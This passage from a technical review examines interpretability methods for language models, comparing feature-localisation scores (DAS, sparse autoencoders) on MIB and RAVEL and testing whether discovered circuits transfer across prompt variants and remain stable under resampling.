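Results can depend heavily on the choice of inputs, as with the carried 1 in addition. DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when the counterfactuals changed it and kept much else fixed, but failed with random pairs of sums. Mueller and colleagues think DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the first set. The carry may be harder to find in Gemma because Gemma splits numbers into single digits, a difference between the models that is unrelated to size.

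To test a change of format, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, learned subspaces in Gemma for the position of the right option in the colour questions, then changed the option labels without retraining. With lowercase letters in both base and source, the swap always worked. When only the source had digit labels, it worked on 92 to 96 percent of pairs. When the base had digit labels, it worked on only 45 to 49 percent, although the model answers 95 percent of such questions correctly.

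DAS and their own method gave similar results. The digit prompts evidently contain the position in a form that works elsewhere, but the model doesn't rely on that subspace alone to answer them. A test that varied only the source would not have shown this.

Newer methods have changed the top of the ranking. In the 2025 competition, Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to DAS during training. On Llama, their two versions both scored 89 for continent and 79 for language, and scored 78 and 79 respectively for country. The simpler version was no better than DAS on the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featuriser can find features the model does not have, so the gains need more checks.

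Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) came close to DAS in *From Directions to Regions* without using the variable to learn the coordinates. They divide activations into regions and give each region a centre and a few directions of variation. They then train a mask on interventions to select among these. At the best layer, the method scored 85.7 for continent on Gemma and 81.6 on Llama, slightly above DAS on both. It scored higher than SAE latents for all three attributes on both models.

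On the colour questions it fell well behind DAS, scoring 80.2 against 92.0 on Gemma and 70.5 against 91.7 on Llama. The regions' centres alone were enough for the city attributes, but without the directions the Gemma score on the colour questions fell from 80 to 39. So a method can be nearly the best at locating facts about cities but mediocre at locating the position of an answer. Shafran and colleagues report validation scores, while their figures for the other methods come from MIB, so a lead of about a point is weak evidence that one method is better.

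### Is the lead of supervised methods built into the scoring?

DAS trains on interventions with known correct outputs, and RAVEL and MIB both test it on the same kind of intervention. Mueller and colleagues find its lead unsurprising and treat its score as a reference for methods that learn their coordinates without known outputs. How much the lead reveals about the model is therefore debatable.

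The poor result for sparse autoencoders is harder to attribute to scoring, because MIB trains the same kind of mask over their latents as over neurons. Mueller and colleagues also add back whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which avoids the loss of accuracy that Chaudhary and Geiger saw on GPT-2. This may still handicap the autoencoders, because the part added back comes from the base input. If that part contains some of the information about Paris's country, no choice of latents can replace it with information about Tokyo's.

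Muratore and Mathis separated the effect of having right answers from the effect of training on interventions. Their method learns a subspace from interventions, as DAS does, but takes its target from the model's own probabilities for the possible answers on the source prompt, so nobody has to supply the right answer. With the same amount of data and training, it performs about as well as DAS on MIB's multiple-choice task. On RAVEL, it beats the other published methods in all but one case but trails DAS for every attribute and model they measured, which they attribute to the model spreading its probability over many possible values.

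For the position variable on Gemma, they also varied the training supervision one element at a time. Training with right answers and the benchmark's own pairs gave 91.4 percent. Replacing the right answers with the model's probabilities lowered this to 89.9 percent. Also drawing the source inputs from a smaller pool lowered it further, to 84.2 percent, so the range of source inputs mattered more than the labels.

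On the easy ARC questions, the subspace trained on right answers scored slightly higher by MIB's measure (71.5 against 70.0). But MIB only scores cases where the model is right. When Muratore and Mathis used sources the model had answered wrongly, the swap passed on the model's actual answer in 72.1 percent of pairs for the subspace trained on right answers, and in 85.9 percent for theirs. MIB's scoring therefore slightly favours right-answer labels, because it leaves out the cases where those labels differ from the model's answers.

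Most of the lead seems to come simply from training on interventions. We need a different kind of test to tell whether that training makes a feature better or only better at this test. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores methods by how well they steer a model's written output towards a concept. Mueller and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders struggle against simple baselines there too.

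Shafran and colleagues ran a version of that test on Gemma and Llama. They changed each model's activations as it continued the words "I think that", and had another language model rate how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat all the unsupervised methods, and so did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples. But difference-in-means, which also uses labels, lost to Shafran and colleagues' method in most settings. So labels help some methods even when the test isn't an interchange intervention, but methods that use labels don't always do better.

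SAEBench and the RAVEL test in *C²R* cannot show whether the ranking holds, because they compare sparse autoencoders only with one another. The HyperDAS experiments by Sun and colleagues compare HyperDAS with MDAS, and both methods train on interventions. MDAS training also varies between papers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains MDAS to isolate language on Llama-3.1 8B and samples five pairs about language for every pair about other attributes, so the resulting scores may not match those of an MDAS trained with a different ratio.

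### Whether different tests of localisation agree

Before MIB, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used two tests to compare five methods for finding where a model stores a memorised passage. In one, they trained new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method found those weights. In the other, they switched off the neurons each method had picked and measured how much of a passage from its original training the model forgot. The two tests ranked the methods consistently, although even the successful methods picked neurons that were not specific to one passage.

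In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer would be best to edit to replace a fact. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restores internal states to see which ones bring the right answer back. They tested its usefulness for editing by changing the model's weights at different layers.

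MIB makes a comparison much like that of Chang and colleagues, but the tests give different results. Mueller and colleagues trained a small six-layer transformer to do the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified. They then measured how often a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Score against the known circuit | CMD, Mary and John, GPT-2 | CMD, Mary and John, Qwen |
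|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution with mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Integrated gradients on inputs performs best overall on real models but only ties with information flow on the known circuit. Edge attribution with mean values, which replaces activations with their average instead of a counterfactual value, comes second on the known circuit but does much worse than ordinary edge attribution on GPT-2. The rankings may differ because the small transformer is unlike a model trained on ordinary text, or because faithfulness scores are higher for circuits that reproduce the output, whether or not they contain the connections the model normally uses.

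In a newer counterpart to the work of Hase and colleagues, Muratore and Mathis trained a controller on Gemma to write a requested answer position into a subspace without any source input. The controller succeeded 81.7 percent of the time with a subspace from DAS, 83.9 percent with one from principal components, and 34.2 percent with a random subspace of the same size. DAS scores far higher than principal components on MIB's test for that variable, but it had no advantage when used to control the model. Training the subspace for both purposes together raised the controller's success rate to 94.8 percent.

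### How far the tested models are from current ones

The models in MIB date from 2019 to 2024, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. Work from 2026 mostly uses the same models. Shafran and colleagues use Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and Muratore and Mathis use all four MIB models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new attribution method on MIB's circuits for Llama 3.1, but it averages over three random seeds, which improves on the single runs behind most of the feature scores.

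The strongest systems in use in late 2026 are several generations newer. Most have private weights, so outside researchers cannot run interchange interventions on them. These systems also reason at length and use tools before they answer, while MIB mostly tests answers of one or a few tokens.

Compute already limits which methods can be compared at MIB's model sizes. Mueller and colleagues left out methods that needed more than a week to run. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over connections and did well on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 and Qwen, but it would not fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics card for the larger models. The order of feature methods on RAVEL's cities has held on models of 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, only a fourfold range.

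## Whether a circuit found on one wording works on another

MIB tests circuits for the Mary and John task on new templates, but those templates all share one sentence structure. Transfer is a harder test because the circuit has to stay faithful on a different variant of the task, such as one that adds a third person, puts the sentence in the passive, or replaces Mary with "Person X". If the model still answers correctly but the circuit does not, the model must be using something the circuit leaves out.

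### A circuit that outperformed its own model

The early tests each examined one well-known circuit. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They described it as a simple algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. In a second variant, Mary's name occurs three times. The table shows the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

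| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Published circuit | Newly found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model performs worse on the new prompts, but the circuit performs almost as well as before. Nainani and colleagues define faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the published circuit's faithfulness is 1.29 on one variant and 2.59 on the other.

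They traced the excess to the way researchers test circuits, which is to replace everything outside the circuit with average values. In the original prompts "John" is the only repeated name, so the published circuit has paths into its duplicate-detecting heads only from the second "John". On the new prompts the test therefore cuts off the signal from the second "Mary", and the circuit can discard only John. The full model receives both signals, and one of the heads involved divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

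When Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections. The search added only 10 connections from the second "Mary" and, in the other variant, 10 more from the third. These additions make the circuit worse at the task but closer to the full model, with faithfulness of about 0.77 and 0.78. The heads therefore carried over, but the published list of connections was incomplete for the new prompts. Checking only whether the old circuit still gave the right answer would not have revealed the missing connections.

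### Breaking a circuit without changing the template

A circuit can also fail inside the template it came from. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found this in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* by looking at the worst cases instead of the average. For each of three published circuits, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactual inputs and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all one million combinations. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.

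For the Mary and John circuit, the mean was 5.2 and the maximum 14.6. The worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts, although they did not test this. Their prompts used just eight objects, so the circuit might do worse on others.

The second circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function, also failed. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same counterfactual input, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to output "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt. The third circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year, did much better. Its worst divergence was 5.3, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

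These results are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. A circuit can score "Mary" above "John" by the right margin on average and still give the wrong probabilities to every other word. The adversarial test was also harsher than the original because the counterfactual could differ from the prompt in its object and place as well as its names.

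### Transfer across 136 pairs of variants

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran the transfer test on a much larger scale, with GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of their four tasks were the Mary and John task and addition. The other two were entity binding, where the prompt describes objects in boxes and the model must state what one box contains, and sequence completion, where the model continues a repeating list of names.

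The tasks have 32 variants, which differ in complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) or domain (letters instead of names). Each variant has 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. Each variant's circuit is the 5 percent of connections with the highest attribution scores, estimated with integrated gradients and averaged over the 600 prompts.

Rai and colleagues compare only variants that differ along one of these axes. Let C_i be the circuit found on variant i, D_j the test prompts of variant j, and f the faithfulness. The shortfall when the circuit moves from i to j is

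Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Both terms use the same test prompts, so the transferred circuit does not lose marks merely because variant j is harder.

Rai and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much shortfall would arise by chance. For each variant, they drew two resamples of its 200 test prompts, with replacement, and scored the variant's own circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute difference between the two scores as the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors. The median noise floor was 0.056.

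GPT-2 is too inaccurate on binding and addition to be worth testing, and so is Qwen on addition. Excluding these cases left 137 pairs. Rai and colleagues dropped one of them because the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same on it, which made faithfulness meaningless.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
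| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit found on either variant works on the other in fewer than a third of the pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, and in 98 of those the variants share a sentence pattern and differ in the number of boxes or in which box the prompt asks about.

Only 14 pairs change just the wording, word order or punctuation. They cover the order of the two names, active and passive sentences, commas and full stops in the list of boxes, and three ways of phrasing an addition question. None of the 14 fails in both directions.

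The addition questions are the clearest case where wording makes no practical difference. A circuit found on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" scores 1.01 on "How much is 20 plus 40?", compared with 1.00 for the circuit found on that second phrasing. Even the circuit found on bare sums like "10 + 50 =" scores 1.00 on the first phrasing. Two of the five addition pairs count as one-way transfers because the noise floors for addition are tiny, but no shortfall is larger than about 0.03.

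Circuits for sequence completion transfer in all nine pairs, but this is weaker evidence about wording than it looks, because the variants differ only in how many earlier names the model has to match to predict the next one.

### The last box in the list

One of the largest failures occurs in entity binding on Qwen. The prompt lists eight objects ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and so on) and then asks for the contents of one box. Variants P1 to P8 differ in where that box appears in the list.

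| Circuit found on | Tested on P1 | P2 | P4 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| P4 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| P8 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93 and the circuit found on first-box questions scores 0.27, a shortfall of 0.66. (The main text of the paper gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results put that at 0.80.)

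Most of the P1 circuit's loss comes in a single step, from 0.68 on the seventh box to 0.27 on the eighth, although Rai and colleagues describe transfer as weakening with distance along the list. The P2 circuit drops from 0.83 to 0.33 at the same point, and on Llama the P1 circuit drops from 0.76 to 0.52. The last item therefore seems to be a special case, perhaps because the model has an extra way to retrieve what it read most recently. Nobody has tested that explanation here, but Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding.

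In the other direction, the P8 circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, compared with 0.80 for the P1 circuit. This counts as a success, so transfer between the two circuits works only one way.

### What a one-way transfer means

When transfer between two variants works in only one direction, Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or that the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. Based on their tables, another possible explanation is that one of the two circuits is a poor one.

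On Llama, the circuit found on prompts that name Mary first scores 0.85 both on those prompts and on prompts that name John first. The second score still counts as a failure because the circuit found on the John-first prompts scores 0.99 on them. In five of the 14 one-way pairs for the Mary and John task, the circuit that fails scores at most 0.01 lower on the new prompts than on its own.

A circuit found on other prompts can also outscore a variant's own circuit. GPT-2's circuit for prompts that name John first scores 0.85 on a set that pools both name orders, while the circuit found on the pooled set scores 0.73. Evidently a circuit's quality depends partly on which prompts the method used to find it. The noise floor doesn't include this variation, because bootstrapping resamples the test prompts and keeps the circuit fixed.

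Scores above 1 cause the opposite problem. On Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer. But that score is a worse match to the model than the 0.27 in the table above when measured by distance from 1, as in MIB's CMD. The published circuit in Nainani and colleagues' experiments would also pass, because it scores higher than the model on the new prompts.

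For GPT-2, Rai and colleagues also ran the search with exact patching, so we can check how much of this comes from weak circuits. Each cell below gives the transferred circuit's score, followed in brackets by the score of the circuit found on the tested prompts.

| Circuit found on → tested on | Integrated gradients | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Plain → extra sentence about Mary | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.95 (0.92) |
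| Extra sentence about Mary → plain | 0.55 (0.73) | 0.94 (0.94) |
| Mary named first → John named first | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.54 (0.94) |
| John named first → Mary named first | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.93 (0.87) |
| Names → letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.62 (0.90) |
| Letters → names | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.94) |

The extra sentence mentions Mary a second time, so these prompts are the same kind that Nainani and colleagues used. With integrated gradients, the circuit found on them appears to fail on plain prompts. With exact patching, both circuits are far better and transfer well in both directions, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 reuses all its heads. The one-way failure was therefore probably a product of the discovery method. The failures on name order and on letters occur with both methods, so they are much more likely to reflect something in the model.

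### Why name order matters in GPT-2

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported subtle differences between GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders. Franco, Rohr and colleagues examined these differences in more detail in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). Their method traces a separate circuit for every prompt. It starts from an attention head, identifies the earlier components that caused the head to attend where it did, and repeats the process for those components. It also records the direction in the residual stream that carries each signal, which an ordinary list of connections leaves out.

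One study found circuits for prompts with both name orders and 15 surface wordings, then grouped the prompts whose circuits were most alike. GPT-2's circuits formed two groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more and smaller groups, which corresponded to wording. The kind of prompt change that alters the circuit can therefore differ between two small models on the same task.

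In GPT-2 the same head copies the name to the output in both groups, but it receives very different signals. When John comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store"), earlier heads mark Mary as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When Mary comes first, the mark cannot identify her, and the copying head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

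This may explain why the circuit found on Mary-first prompts fails when John comes first. Mary-first prompts would not need the connections that mark the second item, so the circuit would leave them out. This is only an inference, because Franco and colleagues compared the circuits' structure and did not run one group's circuit on the other group's prompts.

Their result is compatible with that of Nainani and colleagues, who found the same set of heads at work in every variant, since a head can stay in the circuit while the information it receives changes. Nainani and colleagues also found that name order matters. When both names occur twice, GPT-2 does better if Mary comes first, and one early head mostly attends to whichever name came first.

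Name order makes less difference in the larger models. In Qwen, the circuit found on each order also works on the other. In Llama, transfer between the two orders is classified as one-way, but each circuit scores about the same on both.

### The seven pairs that fail both ways

Rai and colleagues regard cases where each variant's circuit fails on the other variant as their strongest evidence that a model handles the two differently. Each cell again gives the transferred circuit's score, with the score of the tested variant's own circuit in brackets.

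| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names, letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Qwen | Names, letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama | Names, letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Llama | Three people, extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Qwen | Third box, eighth box | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Fourth box, eighth box | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |
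| Llama | First box, eighth box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |

The change from names to letters gives the most convincing evidence against transfer, because the circuit fails on all three models. But this change alters more than the vocabulary. The letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", so the model has to answer after "Person" instead of after "to", and it has to distinguish two people whose names share a first word.

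Some of the other pairs barely count as failures. The circuit for the eighth box falls short on the fourth by 0.059, against a noise floor of 0.053. On the third box it scores 0.96, which is closer to the model than the 1.08 scored by the third box's own circuit. It counts as a failure there only because that circuit overshoots the model.

Most of these circuits still recover more than half of the model's behaviour on the other variant. Circuits from different tasks do much worse.

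### A mixed dataset gives one circuit with a high score

That comparison between tasks comes from another experiment, in which Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset contains two mechanisms and the researcher doesn't know it. They replaced half of the 600 addition prompts with entity-binding prompts and found a single circuit for the mixture. The results below are for Llama.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
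|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit has a negative score on binding, which means it does worse than the empty circuit. The binding circuit is nearly useless for addition. The circuit from the mixture has the same number of connections and does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task.

This happens because the method averages each connection's attribution score over all the prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Suppose one connection scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on binding, a second scores 0 on addition and 0.8 on binding, and a third scores 0.05 on both. On an even mixture of the two tasks, the first two average 0.4 and the third 0.05, so the method keeps the first two and drops the third. If it keeps 5 percent of all connections, the important ones for both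 tasks can fit.

The composition of the real circuit is consistent with this. Of its connections, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither.

The effect extended beyond this pair. Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with integrated gradients, and every circuit found on an even mixture of two tasks scored at least 0.46 on both. On GPT-2, a circuit found on sequence completion scored −0.47 on the Mary and John task, while the circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when only 30 percent of the prompts came from the Mary and John task, the mixed circuit reached 88 percent of the score of the circuit found on that task alone.

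Seven of nine pairs showed the effect with plain edge attribution. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on binding, so it was in effect a circuit for only one of the tasks.

A circuit can score well on a varied dataset even if the model uses different mechanisms for different templates. If a researcher pools eleven templates and finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9, the model may process all eleven in the same way, or the circuit may combine parts that serve different templates. Either could produce the same pooled score. To tell them apart, the researcher has to find a circuit on each template separately and test it on the others.

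Pooling can also hide a mechanism that the circuit misses. Suppose a tenth of the prompts use a second mechanism, and the circuit scores 0 on those prompts and 0.95 on the rest. The mean is still about 0.86. The romantic objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found could use such a second mechanism, which an average over all objects would hide.

### Grouping the prompts before looking for a circuit

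Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before finding a circuit for each group. For every prompt, they compute the attribution score of every connection and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 percent of the total. They compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt with PCA and group the prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, without using task or variant labels. They then run an existing circuit discovery method on each group.

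The grouping worked very well on mixtures of different tasks. It produced seven groups each on GPT-2 and Qwen and eleven on Llama, each with prompts from a single task. Each group's circuit was faithful mainly on its own task. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, and on GPT-2 the resulting circuits worked about equally well on all the tasks.

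Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that fail both ways, the grouping separated the variants. All of the Mary and John prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the binding prompts were placed in a group made up mostly of one variant, compared with 50 percent under random assignment. By faithfulness score, however, different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random splits produced such a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

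For these harder cases, Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of variants. When a statistical rule chose the number of groups instead, it typically chose about ten, although there were two or three variants. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know the right number, and would also need a way to decide which group's circuit applies to a new prompt.

Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test, and those about name order hold up fairly well. On GPT-2, the grouping roughly separated prompts that name Mary first from those that name John first, as Franco and colleagues found with a different method. On Qwen and Llama, it put both orders in the same group, as those models' transfer scores would suggest.

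## Whether circuits that look different are different mechanisms

When a method finds different circuits for two templates, the model may be processing the templates differently. Alternatively, the model may process both in the same way through redundant connections, and the method keeps a different subset of them for each template.

Suppose connections p and q carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them. A search that removes connections one at a time drops one and must then keep the other. If p has a slightly smaller measured effect than q on active sentences, and a slightly larger one on passive sentences, the search keeps q for actives and p for passives. Each circuit still works on both kinds of sentence. If the model instead used only q for actives and only p for passives, the search would return the same two circuits, but each would fail on the other kind of sentence.

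### What edge overlap can show

Researchers usually compare circuits by edge overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67, if they share 80 connections, and 0.33 if they share 50. Two random circuits that each keep a fraction p of the model's connections would have an overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 when p is 5 percent and 0.11 when p is 20 percent. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore far above chance, even though about 43 percent of each circuit is missing from the other.

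Overlap can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two attribution methods on six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the attention heads and MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the examples. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks had a mean overlap of 0.56. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a mean overlap of only 0.23. (These figures count shared components, not connections.)

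High overlap between circuits is not good evidence of a shared mechanism either. When Li and Subramani disabled a task's own circuit, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points more than when they disabled another task's circuit using one attribution method, and by 5.4 points more using the other. The circuits share many MLP blocks, which seem to matter for nearly everything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4 percent of the components but up to 41 percent of a circuit.

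Individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons did far more damage than disabling another task's, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of only 4 percent of each example's circuit, compared with 89 percent for whole components. So the same model can seem to reuse most of a circuit across examples or very little of it, depending on whether the researcher counts components or neurons.

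### How much circuits change when only the sample changes

Before attributing a difference between circuits to the template, a researcher needs to know how much circuits vary when the template stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and found a circuit for each resample, then did the same for freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean overlap between circuits from the same test, for every case with all three tests. In the year task, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year.

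| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year task, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year task, Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mary and John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the same prompts did, but the circuits from resampling were also much worse at matching the full model's answers. On the Mary and John task, Llama's circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of inputs, compared with 16 percent for those from paraphrased prompts.

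Some of the circuits were also tiny. In one standard configuration, the instruction-tuned model's circuit for the Mary and John task had only seven connections. Two circuits of that size that share six connections have an overlap of only 6/8, or 0.75. The low figures for resampling may therefore show mainly that the method found poor circuits.

Part of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on single inputs, and found that the standard deviation of the effect across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effect with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not be enough to identify a single circuit. Unstable circuits are compatible with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since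 more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

### Conductance instead of integrated gradients

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of this noise to the formula for integrated gradients. Suppose the input moves in K equal steps from the counterfactual to the base input. Let aᵏ be an activation after k steps, and let gᵏ be the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation at the same point. Integrated gradients give the activation the score

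IG = (aᴷ − a⁰)/K × (g⁰ + g¹ + … + gᴷ⁻¹)

This gives every slope the same weight, as if the activation moved by the same amount at each step. Conductance weights each slope by the distance the activation actually moved:

Conductance = g⁰(a¹ − a⁰) + g¹(a² − a¹) + … + gᴷ⁻¹(aᴷ − aᴷ⁻¹)

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the input goes from 0 to 3 and the output is the sum of two branches.

| Input | Change in activation | Slope of output | Change in output |
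|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

This branch contributes 2/3 to the output, which is also its conductance. Its activation moves by 5/3 in total, so integrated gradients score it (5/3)/3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 10/9. In the second branch the activation moves by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so its contribution is 1, and both formulas give 1. Integrated gradients therefore rank the first branch higher, although the second contributes more. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3 for the two integrated-gradient scores because it drops a factor of 1/3, which does not affect the order.)

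Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer's residual stream is such a sum, but later layers combine its parts in more complicated ways, so the proof only partly applies to transformers.

The test of the method used four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task, drawn from about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits, keeping templates separate. It covered subject–verb agreement, the Mary and John task and the year task, on four models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. Circuits found with conductance overlapped as much as or more than those found with integrated gradients. They were not consistently more faithful, so the gain is in repeatability.

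### Circuits that cluster by template

Wu and colleagues used conductance scores to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, drawn from many templates, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They generally made the circuits large enough for faithfulness to differ from 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

The clearest result is for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must continue a phrase such as "The senators like to watch television shows and" with a plural verb. The circuits formed two groups that shared almost no connections, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. The circuits also varied by template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, though, even circuits with about 20 percent of all connections missed the faithfulness target.

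Equivalent circuits can still cluster by template if the search method chooses among them systematically. In the example with p and q, the search picks one connection for every active sentence and the other for every passive one, even though both connections do the same job. Choosing at random would not produce these clusters, because circuits for prompts from the same template would differ as much as circuits for prompts from different templates.

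The agreement templates also differ in sentence structure as well as wording. The verb has to agree with the last word in "The teachers the parent", but with a noun several words back in the prompt about senators. The model may well need different heads to find the two nouns, so the comparison is weaker evidence about paraphrases than about changes in sentence structure.

Wu and colleagues report one transfer test, between these two prompts. The prompts' circuits have 712 and 754 connections, with an overlap of 0.13. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

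| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

They interpret the −0.22 as a circuit pushing the output in the wrong direction, but a circuit that does very little could also produce it. An empty circuit would give the same score as the counterfactual, "The teachers the parents", and that score is presumably negative because a plural verb is correct there. We can't tell the two explanations apart without the counterfactual's score. The failure also occurs in only one direction, since the senators prompt keeps most of its score with the borrowed circuit.

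A task can have unlimited templates without needing unlimited circuits. If every agreement template used one of two circuits, those two would be complete. The unlimited number of templates therefore does not by itself establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Transfer tests by Rai and colleagues also provide evidence that many wordings can share a circuit, since no change of wording alone failed in both directions. Wu and colleagues add that steering a model through a circuit found on some templates may fail on others.

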